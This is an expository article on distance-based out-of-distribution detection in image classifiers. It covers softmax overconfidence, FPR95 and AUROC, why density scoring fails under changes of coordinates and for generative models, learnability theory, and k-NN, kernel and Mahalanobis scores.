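# Out-of-distribution confidence from distance to training data: density, kernels, representations and dimension

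## Confidence, unfamiliar inputs and how detectors are scored

A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs can only answer "cat" or "dog". Given a photograph of an aeroplane, it still returns one of them, with a probability that can be high. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to catch such inputs. Distance-based methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples, or how thinly they are spread around it, and lower confidence as the distance grows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), who give the aeroplane example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that a detector built from a classifier's own training data can reliably catch such inputs.

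The training distribution is the process that produced the training examples, such as pet owners taking pictures. An input from the same process is in-distribution (ID), whether or not it was among the training examples, and an input from any other process is OOD. The cat-and-dog model cannot answer "neither" because it is built on the assumption that no classes exist beyond those in the training set. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls this the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

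### From an image to a score

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last list before the class scores is called the feature vector, or representation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a network for small colour images whose feature vector has 512 entries. A final layer converts the feature vector into one class score (a "logit") per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Class scores of 3 for cat and 1 for dog give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The largest probability, here 0.88, is the softmax confidence.

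Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 103 and 101 give the top class the same confidence, 0.88, as scores of −7 and −9, so softmax discards any sign that all the classes fit badly.

A detector gives each input a score for how familiar it is and flags the input as OOD if the score falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used softmax confidence as the score, and researchers still compare newer methods against it. Sun and colleagues instead used the negative of a distance in feature space, so that inputs closer to the training data score higher. With either score, researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires no OOD data.

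### New classes and changed conditions

An aeroplane belongs to a class that was not in the training data, so every label the model can give is wrong. Researchers call this a semantic shift. In a covariate shift, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, the conditions have changed but "dog" is still correct. Benchmarks tend to count the blurred photograph as ID, even though it comes from another distribution if every training photograph was sharp. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the most widely used test suite, argue that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog, so the suite's standard scores measure only the detection of new classes.

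Changed conditions alone can cause serious errors. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment in which researchers showed Claude, a language model that also accepts images, a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto and blurred it step by step. Claude's answer changed from the name of the bridge to "Kyoto" and then to Lake Como in Italy, while its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90%.

New classes also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For a model trained on cats and dogs, a fox is near OOD and a page of handwriting is far OOD. In the first version of the suite, *OpenOOD* (2022), near datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while the images in far datasets also look obviously different.

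### Label noise and lack of data

A model's prediction can be uncertain for two unrelated reasons. One is uncertainty that comes from the data itself, called aleatoric uncertainty, which collecting more of the same data does not remove. For example, some photographs are ambiguous, and people disagree about how to label them. Valdenegro-Toro compares this to measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings vary however often you repeat the measurement.

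Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. If the training set has a hundred photographs of dogs and one of a cat, the model will do badly on cats, and adding more cat photographs will fix this. Every distance-based method starts from the premise that epistemic uncertainty should be low where training points are plentiful and rise where they are sparse. A softmax confidence of 0.55 isn't enough to tell whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric.

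### Why softmax confidence can stay high far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a very common type of network, the ReLU network, becomes more confident as inputs grow less like its training data. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region the class scores follow a linear rule, f(x) = Vx + a, with one row of V for each class.

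Suppose an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α. The regions are convex and finite in number, so beyond some value of α the point αx stays in the same region. From there on, each class score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two rows of V are identical, the class with the highest rate gains an ever larger lead over the rest, without limit. With a single rival class, softmax turns a lead of 1 into a confidence of 0.73, a lead of 5 into 0.993 and a lead of 10 into 0.99995, and the confidence approaches 1 as the lead grows. Dividing all class scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, slows this increase but does not change the limit.

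The architecture causes this overconfidence, not softmax. Hein and colleagues also showed that a network whose class scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points, each fading with distance, approaches equal probabilities for all classes as the input moves far from every training point. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proved that adding a suitably built extra class prevents this overconfidence, because the extra class dominates the original ones far from the data.

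It is less clear how much the theorem matters for photographs, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no real image can be infinitely far away. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed was only 8.1. The scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but after the researchers forced the pixel values back to between 0 and 1, the classifier still gave 99.9% of the inputs more than 95% confidence.

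The same classifier's average confidence was 0.949 on its own test images, 0.764 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs of other objects), 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. A random guess among ten classes would warrant a confidence of 0.1. Confidence was lower on all the unfamiliar images, but it was higher on house numbers and noise than on CIFAR-100, even though CIFAR-100 looks far more like the training data. One network from 2018 is weak evidence for a general law, but it is enough to show that softmax confidence need not fall as inputs get further from the training data.

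### Computing FPR95 and AUROC by hand

A misleading level of confidence can still yield a useful ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, yet real digits usually scored higher still, so a threshold could separate most of the noise. Researchers therefore grade detectors on how well they order inputs. Take ten invented softmax confidences from the cat-and-dog model:

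| Inputs | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|
| Five cats and dogs (ID) | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.88, 0.62 |
| Five other things (OOD) | 0.95, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.53 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is 0.62. Three of the five OOD inputs score above it (0.95, 0.71 and 0.66), so FPR95 is 60%.

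AUROC is the chance that a random ID input gets a more familiar score than a random OOD input. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs to compare. The ID inputs at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.96 each beat all five OOD inputs, the one at 0.88 beats four, and the one at 0.62 beats two. That makes 21 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5. (A tie counts as half a win.)

FPR95 depends heavily on the few least typical ID inputs because they set the threshold. Raising the lowest ID score from 0.62 to 0.80 cuts FPR95 from 60% to 20%, while AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.92.

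Papers also differ in which class they treat as the one to detect when computing FPR95. Zhang and colleagues choose OOD, so their FPR95 is the share of *ID* inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the original ten scores, this gives 40% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

FPR95 estimates are also less precise when they come from fewer OOD images. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) note in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that, for a fixed threshold, the standard error of FPR95 on n OOD images is at most 1/(2√n). This bound is about 2 percentage points for 655 images and 22 for the five images above.

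Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in use. Suppose 10 inputs in 1,000 are OOD and the detector has a fairly good FPR95 of 20%. It flags 8 of the 10, along with about 50 of the 990 familiar inputs, so roughly six in seven flags are false alarms. Neither measure assesses calibration either, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often predictions are right.

### The usual test sets

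Most experiments use either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-1K as ID data. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, as near OOD. Their far sets are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). For ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are plant photographs from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same suite.

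ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to sort OOD sets into "near" and "far" by meaning, as is done for CIFAR-10, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how hard they were for existing detectors. Softmax confidence from a standard network then reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the near sets and 0.85 on the far ones, while nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.71 and 0.90. Because the near sets were chosen to be harder, the findings are the size of the gap and that softmax confidence does better on the near sets while nearest-neighbour distance does better on the far ones.

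Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the popular OOD sets for ImageNet and found many that contained an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra filed under "striped". In response, they built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") and checked every image by eye. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead searched ImageNet's validation images for labelling errors and found 655 that belong to none of the thousand classes. They then ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong classifier, and recorded the best result on each set.

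| OOD set | Images | Share showing an ImageNet object | Best FPR95 with EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | removed by hand | 16.9% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| Places | 10,000 | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | removed by hand | 65.0% |

The rows for Textures and Places need care. More than half of the images in Places contain ImageNet objects, so a detector that spotted all of these objects would correctly accept those images as familiar and still have an FPR95 above 50%. The 25.3% in the table is lower partly because the detector misses some of the objects. On the clean sets, FPR95 measures how often the detector accepts unfamiliar images. It ranges from 16.9% to 65.0% across those sets for the same classifier, so a single FPR95 is of very little use unless the OOD set is named.

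### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Hendrycks and Gimpel asked both whether an input comes from another distribution and whether the model's prediction on it will be wrong. The answers often differ. A model may label a sharp photograph of a fluffy dog "cat", which is a wrong prediction on a familiar input, or correctly label a blurred dog "dog" even though the blur makes the input unfamiliar. An unfamiliar input guarantees a wrong prediction only when it belongs to a new class, such as the aeroplane.

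A score that does well on one question can do poorly on the other. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so low confidence in any single label is appropriate, even though the images are in-distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues tested detection scores computed from a classifier's class scores and found that they separated these photographs poorly from images of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

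Training choices can also improve OOD detection while making a network worse at predicting its own errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and another on images pasted together from pieces of two photographs. The second network was better at flagging handwritten digits as OOD but worse at ranking its own mistakes on familiar images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that, across several earlier studies, methods tuned for OOD detection generally do worse at predicting errors.

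Li, Sha and colleagues propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, to decide whether the input is familiar and whether to trust the label. In their tests, using the familiarity score alongside softmax confidence helped a good deal when the OOD inputs were far from the training data, but very little when they were near.

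## Why low density is taken as a sign of an unfamiliar input, and when that fails

Density is the amount of probability per unit of volume. It is high where training points lie close together, and distances to those points are short there, so most distance scores are proxies for density. The usual argument for flagging low-density inputs combines Bayes' rule with an assumption about where out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs fall, and most of the argument's failures come from that assumption.

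### From Bayes' rule to a density threshold

Suppose that a share ε of the inputs reaching a model are OOD and the rest are ID. Write p_in(z) for the density of ID inputs at the feature vector z, and p_out(z) for the density of OOD inputs there. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input at z is ID:

P(ID | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p_out(z) shows that the probability depends on z only through the ratio p_in(z)/p_out(z) and increases with it. The best possible detector accepts an input when this ratio exceeds a threshold. The share ε affects the best threshold but not how inputs rank.

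A detector built from ID data alone can estimate p_in but not p_out. The usual solution is to assume that OOD inputs are spread evenly, which makes p_out constant. The ratio p_in/p_out is then proportional to p_in, so a threshold on p_in is optimal. According to *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021), Christopher Bishop had already interpreted density scoring as a ratio with a uniform density in the denominator.

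A one-dimensional example shows how much the usefulness of density depends on where OOD inputs fall. Let ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), let OOD inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10, and let ε be 10%. An input at 0 is then ID with probability 98.6%, one at 3 with probability 44% and one at 4 with probability 2.4%, so density ranks them correctly. Now let the OOD inputs cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An input at 0 is ID with probability 47%, and one at 1 is almost certainly ID. Density now ranks them in the wrong order, because the point with the highest ID density is also the point most likely to be OOD.

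A density threshold stays optimal even when OOD inputs are not spread evenly, as long as p_in/p_out rises with p_in. In the theory behind their nearest-neighbour detector, Sun and colleagues assume that p_out is constant where p_in is low and zero where p_in is high. Under that assumption, if the distance to the k-th neighbour is used to estimate density, a threshold on that distance gives the same decisions as Bayes' rule. But the assumption rules out OOD inputs in the densest region, where a density threshold would fail to detect them.

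### A change of coordinates can flatten any density

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates used to measure volume. Let x follow the standard normal distribution, and replace it with u = Φ(x), the share of the distribution that lies below x. This loses no information, because x can be recovered from u. The density of u is the density of x divided by the slope of Φ, which is the rate at which the map stretches the line at that point. That slope is the normal density itself, so u has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The point x = 4, which only about 3 draws in 100,000 exceed, is about 3,000 times less dense than x = 0 in the original coordinate but equally dense in the new one.

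The table adds the evenly spread OOD inputs from the earlier example and follows both densities through the change.

| | At x = 0 (u = 0.5) | At x = 4 (u = 0.99997) |
|---|---|---|
| p_in measured in x | 0.399 | 0.000134 |
| p_out measured in x | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| p_in measured in u | 1 | 1 |
| p_out measured in u | 0.125 | 374 |
| p_in / p_out, in either | 7.98 | 0.0027 |

Changing coordinates leaves the ratio unchanged because the stretching factor cancels, but a constant p_out does not stay constant. An even spread in x is concentrated near the ends of the u scale. Conversely, an even spread in u is the normal distribution itself in x, which would make OOD inputs indistinguishable from ID ones. "p_out is constant" therefore has no meaning until the coordinates are specified, and choosing them amounts to choosing p_out.

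Given unlimited data, a perfect classifier reaches the same verdict on an object whether it receives raw pixels or any other form that preserves the information. Le Lan and Dinh argue that an anomaly detector should do the same. Density scoring violates this principle in any number of dimensions. They prove that an invertible map can turn essentially any strictly positive density into a uniform one, and that another, which changes only a single coordinate, can give the points almost any ranking. Fixing the overall distribution in advance, for example as a Gaussian, does not help, because in two or more dimensions some map leaves the distribution as a whole unchanged while swapping the densities of a chosen familiar point and a chosen anomaly.

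They also built an example in ordinary colour values, using an image of near-black pixels with a scattering of white ones. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the white pixels occupy such a small volume of colour space that their density equals that of the black ones, and a perfect density model flags only a particular dark grey. They conclude that detecting anomalies requires prior knowledge about them, and that it is better to state this knowledge openly, for example by specifying p_out, than to leave it hidden in the choice of features.

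Density can still be defended as a score. The principle concerns unlimited data, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that with limited data a good representation helps any learner. They also grant that practitioners rarely design features that would defeat a density score. If equal steps in a feature space correspond to roughly equal changes in what an image shows, it is reasonable to guess that OOD inputs are spread evenly in that space, and therefore to use density as a score. This defence depends entirely on the quality of the features. When there are many dimensions, the features have to be very good, because small distortions multiply. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, stretching every value by 1% around one image but not around another changes the two images' relative density by a factor of about 2 × 10¹³.

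### The densest point need not be typical

In high dimensions, density can also be highest where samples almost never fall, even if the coordinates are left unchanged. For example, a Gaussian whose 1,000 coordinates are independent standard normal variables has its highest density at the origin. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of 1,000 squares that each average 1, so it is usually close to 1,000, and the distance is close to √1000 ≈ 31.6. Almost every sample lies between 29 and 34. The density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times higher than at a distance of 31.6, but there is so little volume near the origin that samples almost never land there.

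The typical set is the region where almost all samples land. Formally, it consists of the points whose negative log density is close to its average over the distribution. This region can exclude the point of highest density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. Grey is the most likely single image under this model, but samples from it almost never look grey.

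Distance scores have the same problem. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the origin lies about 31.6 from every sample, while two samples lie about √2000 ≈ 44.7 apart. With any realistic number of training points, a nearest-neighbour detector would therefore rate the origin as more familiar than a new sample from the training distribution. Whether this matters depends on p_out. If OOD inputs are spread evenly, almost none land at the origin and the error does no harm, but if a broken camera sends plain grey frames, the detector accepts all of them.

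### Generative models and house numbers

Researchers encountered this problem in practice in 2018. A generative model learns the distribution of its training images so that it can produce new ones. Several kinds can also compute the density of a given image, usually called its likelihood. One kind, the normalizing flow, uses the rule from the example with u. An invertible network maps the image to a point in a space with a simple Gaussian distribution, and the image's density is the Gaussian density at that point multiplied by the local stretching factor.

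Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed likelihoods for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. In bits per dimension, where lower means likelier, CIFAR-10's own test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the unfamiliar set. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Two other kinds of generative model behaved in the same way, and averaging five separately trained flows made no difference. However, a flow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN.

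Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to the spread of pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, so they fall inside the CIFAR-10 distribution, like the narrow cluster at 0 in the first example. The researchers calculated approximately that a simplified flow, whose stretching factor is the same for every image, would give house numbers the higher likelihood whatever weights the network had learned. As this explanation implies, moving an image's pixel values towards mid-grey also raised its likelihood.

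### Is the density wrong, or the use of it?

The explanation based on smaller spread describes the failure but leaves open whether a better model would avoid it. In a 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured that house numbers lie in a high-density region outside the typical set. They noted in support that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined how flows compute likelihood in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. Each layer hides some of the pixels and predicts them from the rest, and the better the prediction, the higher the likelihood. In almost any image a pixel resembles its neighbours, so a flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits very well without having seen a digit. The flows could tell two datasets apart when trained explicitly to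 do so, which shows that they did not lack capacity. Detection improved when the researchers narrowed the network that makes the predictions, and when they trained flows on high-level features instead of pixels.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to estimation error. They argue that sampling from CIFAR-10's distribution of animals and vehicles would never produce a house number, so house numbers should have zero true density under it, and models that give them high density are wrong. If house numbers did have high true density, they argue, two implausible things would follow: no test could separate the two sets perfectly, and a wrong model could detect house numbers better than a perfect one. The second consequence is less strange than it sounds, because when the outlier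 density p_out varies, the best score is its ratio to the training density, p_in/p_out, and a model that happened to learn this ratio would beat one that learned p_in exactly. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim of zero density.

That claim is hard to check, because even a tiny probability of CIFAR-10's source producing a house number would reverse it, and a dataset of 50,000 images can't rule out an event that rare. A flow trained on house numbers gives them 2.057 bits per dimension. If CIFAR-10's source produced a house number once in a billion draws, the rarity would add only about 30 bits per image, or 0.01 per dimension. A perfect model of that source would then give house numbers about 2.07 bits per dimension, which is a much higher density than the 3.46 for CIFAR-10's own images.

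*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a generalised typicality test worked well with the same kinds of model, and also concluded that the detection failures are not clear evidence of miscalibration. Le Lan and Dinh object that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the images makes every density positive. This is correct, but so little noise would give an image of a house number a tiny density, not one higher than that of CIFAR-10's own images.

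For these models, estimation error is the better-supported explanation, because Kirichenko's experiments show that flows spread likelihood over smooth images in general. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a small example in which the best fit of an overly simple model peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data. Better estimates would fix this error, but the score would still depend on p_out and on the coordinates.

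### Likelihood ratios and typicality tests

The most direct remedy is to put a p_out back into the formula. A likelihood ratio does this by dividing the density under the trained model by the density under a second, "background" model. Kirichenko and colleagues describe two methods of this kind. Ren and colleagues argued that image backgrounds dominate the likelihood, and trained a separate model to estimate and remove their contribution. Serrà and colleagues found that flows favour simple images, and corrected the likelihood for each image's complexity. Relative Mahalanobis distance applies a similar correction to distances in feature space.

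Likelihood ratios don't depend on the choice of coordinates, which answers Le Lan and Dinh's objection, but using one still requires guessing the background distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out that a ratio is optimal for detecting OOD inputs that match the background, and less able to detect others.

A typicality test still uses a single model but changes the rule for flagging inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues average the negative log density over a batch of inputs and flag the batch if this average is too far from the training average in either direction, so unusually high likelihood can also trigger a flag. They set the cut-off by drawing many random batches from held-out ID images. The test detected the OOD set in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed, although results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between kinds of generative model.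 It misses any OOD set whose likelihoods are close to those of the training data. It also works best on batches, and in most applications inputs do not arrive in groups that are all familiar or all unfamiliar.

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2024), in *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*, tried to adapt the idea to single images by grouping each test image with its nearest neighbours among the other test images. They measured typicality on features from a network trained to place images of the same class close together. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, AUROC was 0.898, against 0.828 for nearest-neighbour distance on the same features. With Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 object classes, as ID data, typicality scored 0.518 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.535, both close to chance. An image's score also depends on which other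 images are in the test set, because its neighbours are drawn from there.

The likelihood failure was still a standard argument against density methods in 2025. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, a paper on clinical decision support from that year, cites it as a known weakness. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, say that density methods can take more resources to train than classifier-based detectors and often perform worse. Both papers rely on earlier experiments. The direct evidence comes from models from 2018 to 2021, so we can infer little from it about how the likelihoods of newer image generators would behave.

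### What a detector can learn without knowing p_out

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that, under a mild condition, for any score computed from the exact p_in there is another distribution that it separates from the ID one no better than chance. No score can therefore be guaranteed to work without an assumption about p_out. For example, suppose ID inputs are standard normal and OOD inputs are the absolute values of standard normal draws. The density p_in is the same at −2 and 2, so density scores have the same distribution in both groups and AUROC is 0.5. A score that used the sign of x would do better here but worse for other choices of p_out.

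In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm that sees only ID data gets ever closer to the best rule available to it as the data grow, at a guaranteed rate, for every allowed pair of ID and OOD distributions. If all pairs are allowed, no algorithm can do this for any non-trivial set of rules, because ID and OOD inputs can occupy the same region. The right decision there depends on how common each is, and an algorithm cannot learn that from ID data alone.

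Even when ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, detection isn't learnable in general. Fang and colleagues show that ordinary fully connected networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the guarantee is of no practical use. They get a more useful result by limiting the possible ID distributions to a finite number. Detection is then learnable only if, for each ID distribution, a single rule is nearly the best both on the ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them.

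Garov and Chaudhuri relax the definition. They ask whether an algorithm succeeds once it has enough data, where the amount needed may depend on the distribution, and separately whether one can fix a sufficient amount in advance.

| What one assumes about ID and OOD inputs | Succeeds eventually? | Can one fix the amount of data in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They occupy separate regions | No | No |
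| A gap of at least τ separates the regions | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| Separate regions, and one of the two densities changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| Separate regions, and the ID region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| Separate regions, a convex ID region, and ID inputs that have a density | Yes | No |

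Separation between the ID and OOD regions is not enough on its own, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many ID distributions, and a point right next to a training example may be ID under one of them and OOD under another. If there is also a gap, so that no OOD input lies within τ of the ID region, an algorithm can safely accept every input within τ of a training point. With enough training points, it accepts nearly all ID inputs. This algorithm is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ.

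The third row of the table supports using both density and distance. If the ID density changes slowly, an algorithm can accept the regions where its estimate of that density is high enough. If the OOD density changes slowly, there can be little OOD probability close to the ID region, so it is enough to accept small balls around the training points.

These guarantees replace the constant p_out with a weaker assumption, but they require knowing the gap or the rate of change beforehand. Both quantities depend on the coordinates. Halving every feature halves the gap, and a network that gives an aeroplane the same feature vector as a cat leaves no gap between them.

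## Three ways to measure closeness to the training data

A distance-based detector measures how close a new input is to the training data. The common measures are the distance to the k-th nearest training point, the average similarity to all training points, and the distance to the nearest class mean. Researchers usually compute these from feature vectors instead of pixels. Each is in effect a density estimate with its own assumptions.

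### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

After training a network, Sun and colleagues pass every training image through it and store the feature vectors, each divided by its length (a step that mattered a lot to their results). For a new image, they compute the feature vector z in the same way and measure its Euclidean distance to every stored vector. The k-th smallest distance is the k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) distance, r_k(z), and the score is −r_k(z).

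With k = 1, a single odd training image could make everything near it look familiar, and a larger k reduces this risk. Sun and colleagues used validation to choose k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th.

To turn the distance into a density, draw a ball around z that just reaches the k-th neighbour, and divide the share of training points in the ball by its volume. With N training points and d features, the estimate is

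p̂(z) = (k − 1) / (N · V(r_k)), where V(r) = π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1)

Here V(r) is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius r, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In two dimensions, V(r) is πr².

The estimate uses k − 1 even though the ball contains k points, counting the one on its edge. Zhao and Lai (2020) explain why in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*. The ball always stops at a training point, so its size depends on the sample. If P is the true probability that a new point lands inside the ball, the average of 1/P over many samples is N/(k − 1). Using k − 1 therefore makes the estimate right on average if the density is constant inside the ball. Using k would double the estimate when k = 2, but inflate it by only 2% when k = 50.

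The density is rarely constant inside the ball. Near the edge of the data, part of the ball is empty, and where data are sparse the ball has to be large. For example, we can estimate the density at 6 from 1,000 draws from the standard normal distribution, with k = 10. The tenth-largest draw is usually near 2.33, so its distance from 6 is about 3.67, the ball is an interval of length 7.34, and the estimate is 9/7,340, or about 0.0012. The true density is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is about 200,000 times lower. Zhao and Lai show that the estimate falls so slowly with distance that its total over all space is infinite, whereas a density must total 1.

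This error matters less for detection than for estimating probabilities. For fixed k and N, a larger distance always gives a lower density estimate, so distance and density rank inputs identically and a detector can skip the volume calculation. A probability estimate, however, depends on the density value itself. Normalised vectors with 512 features lie on the 511-dimensional surface of a sphere, where doubling a small distance divides the estimated density by 2⁵¹¹, or nearly 10¹⁵⁴.

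### Kernel density estimate

A kernel is a function that says how similar two inputs are. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, describes the kernel density estimate as placing a smooth bump on every training point and adding up the bumps:

p̂(z) = (1 / (N h^d)) · Σᵢ K((z − zᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over all training points zᵢ. The usual choice of K is the Gaussian kernel, K(u) = exp(−‖u‖²/2) / (2π)^(d/2), and the bandwidth h sets the width of the bump around each training point. *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) describes how to use this average as an OOD score. The density is low where few bumps overlap, so an input there is suspect.

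*Optimal Recovery of Local Truth* treats the k-NN and kernel estimates as two ways of dividing a probability mass by a volume. The k-NN estimate fixes the number of points and measures the volume that holds them, while the kernel estimate fixes the volume, through h, and measures how much of the data falls inside. If a flat kernel that counts the points within distance h replaces the Gaussian, and h at each location equals the k-NN distance there, the kernel estimate becomes k/(N · V(r_k)). This is the k-NN estimate with k in place of k − 1.

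A fixed bandwidth applies the same width to dense and sparse regions, and it produces the opposite error in the tails. In the example with 1,000 normal draws, the largest is typically about 3.24. With h = 0.3, the Gaussian kernel estimate at 6 is then about 5 × 10⁻²², roughly one ten-trillionth of the true density.

Statisticians have disagreed about whether the k-NN or the kernel estimate is more accurate in the tails. Zhao and Lai cut off their k-NN estimate at large distances and found that its average error shrinks faster than the kernel estimate's as data accumulate. This result requires the density's slope and curvature to shrink along with the density, as they do for a Gaussian. Earlier work had favoured the kernel estimate under the weaker assumption that the curvature is bounded.

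### Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise the training data instead of keeping every point. They first average the feature vectors of each class c to get a mean μ_c. Then they subtract from each training vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences:

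Σ = (1/N) · Σ_c Σ_{i in class c} (zᵢ − μ_c)(zᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ

(On the right, Σ_c and Σ_i are sums.) The diagonal entries of this matrix hold the variance of each feature, and the others record how pairs of features vary together. The score of a new input is the negative of its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

M(z) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

With a single feature, the quantity being minimised is (z − μ_c)²/σ², the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With more features, Σ⁻¹ scales the deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction, so a deviation counts for less where the training data vary a lot.

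If every class is a Gaussian cloud with covariance Σ, then M(z)/2 is, up to a constant, the log density of the nearest cloud. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by a link to the softmax classifier. The log density of class c, leaving out constants, expands to

−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in z, as in the last layer of an ordinary network. But the Mahalanobis score keeps the first term, which contains information about how far z lies from the data as a whole.

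The argument doesn't work in reverse, however. Multiplying every class density by the same function of z also leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so a softmax classifier can be perfectly accurate on features that are far from Gaussian. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian, and they support this by reporting that assigning images to the nearest class mean matched the accuracy of softmax. This shows that the means are useful for classification, but it provides little evidence about the shape of the class distributions far from the means, where OOD detection takes place.

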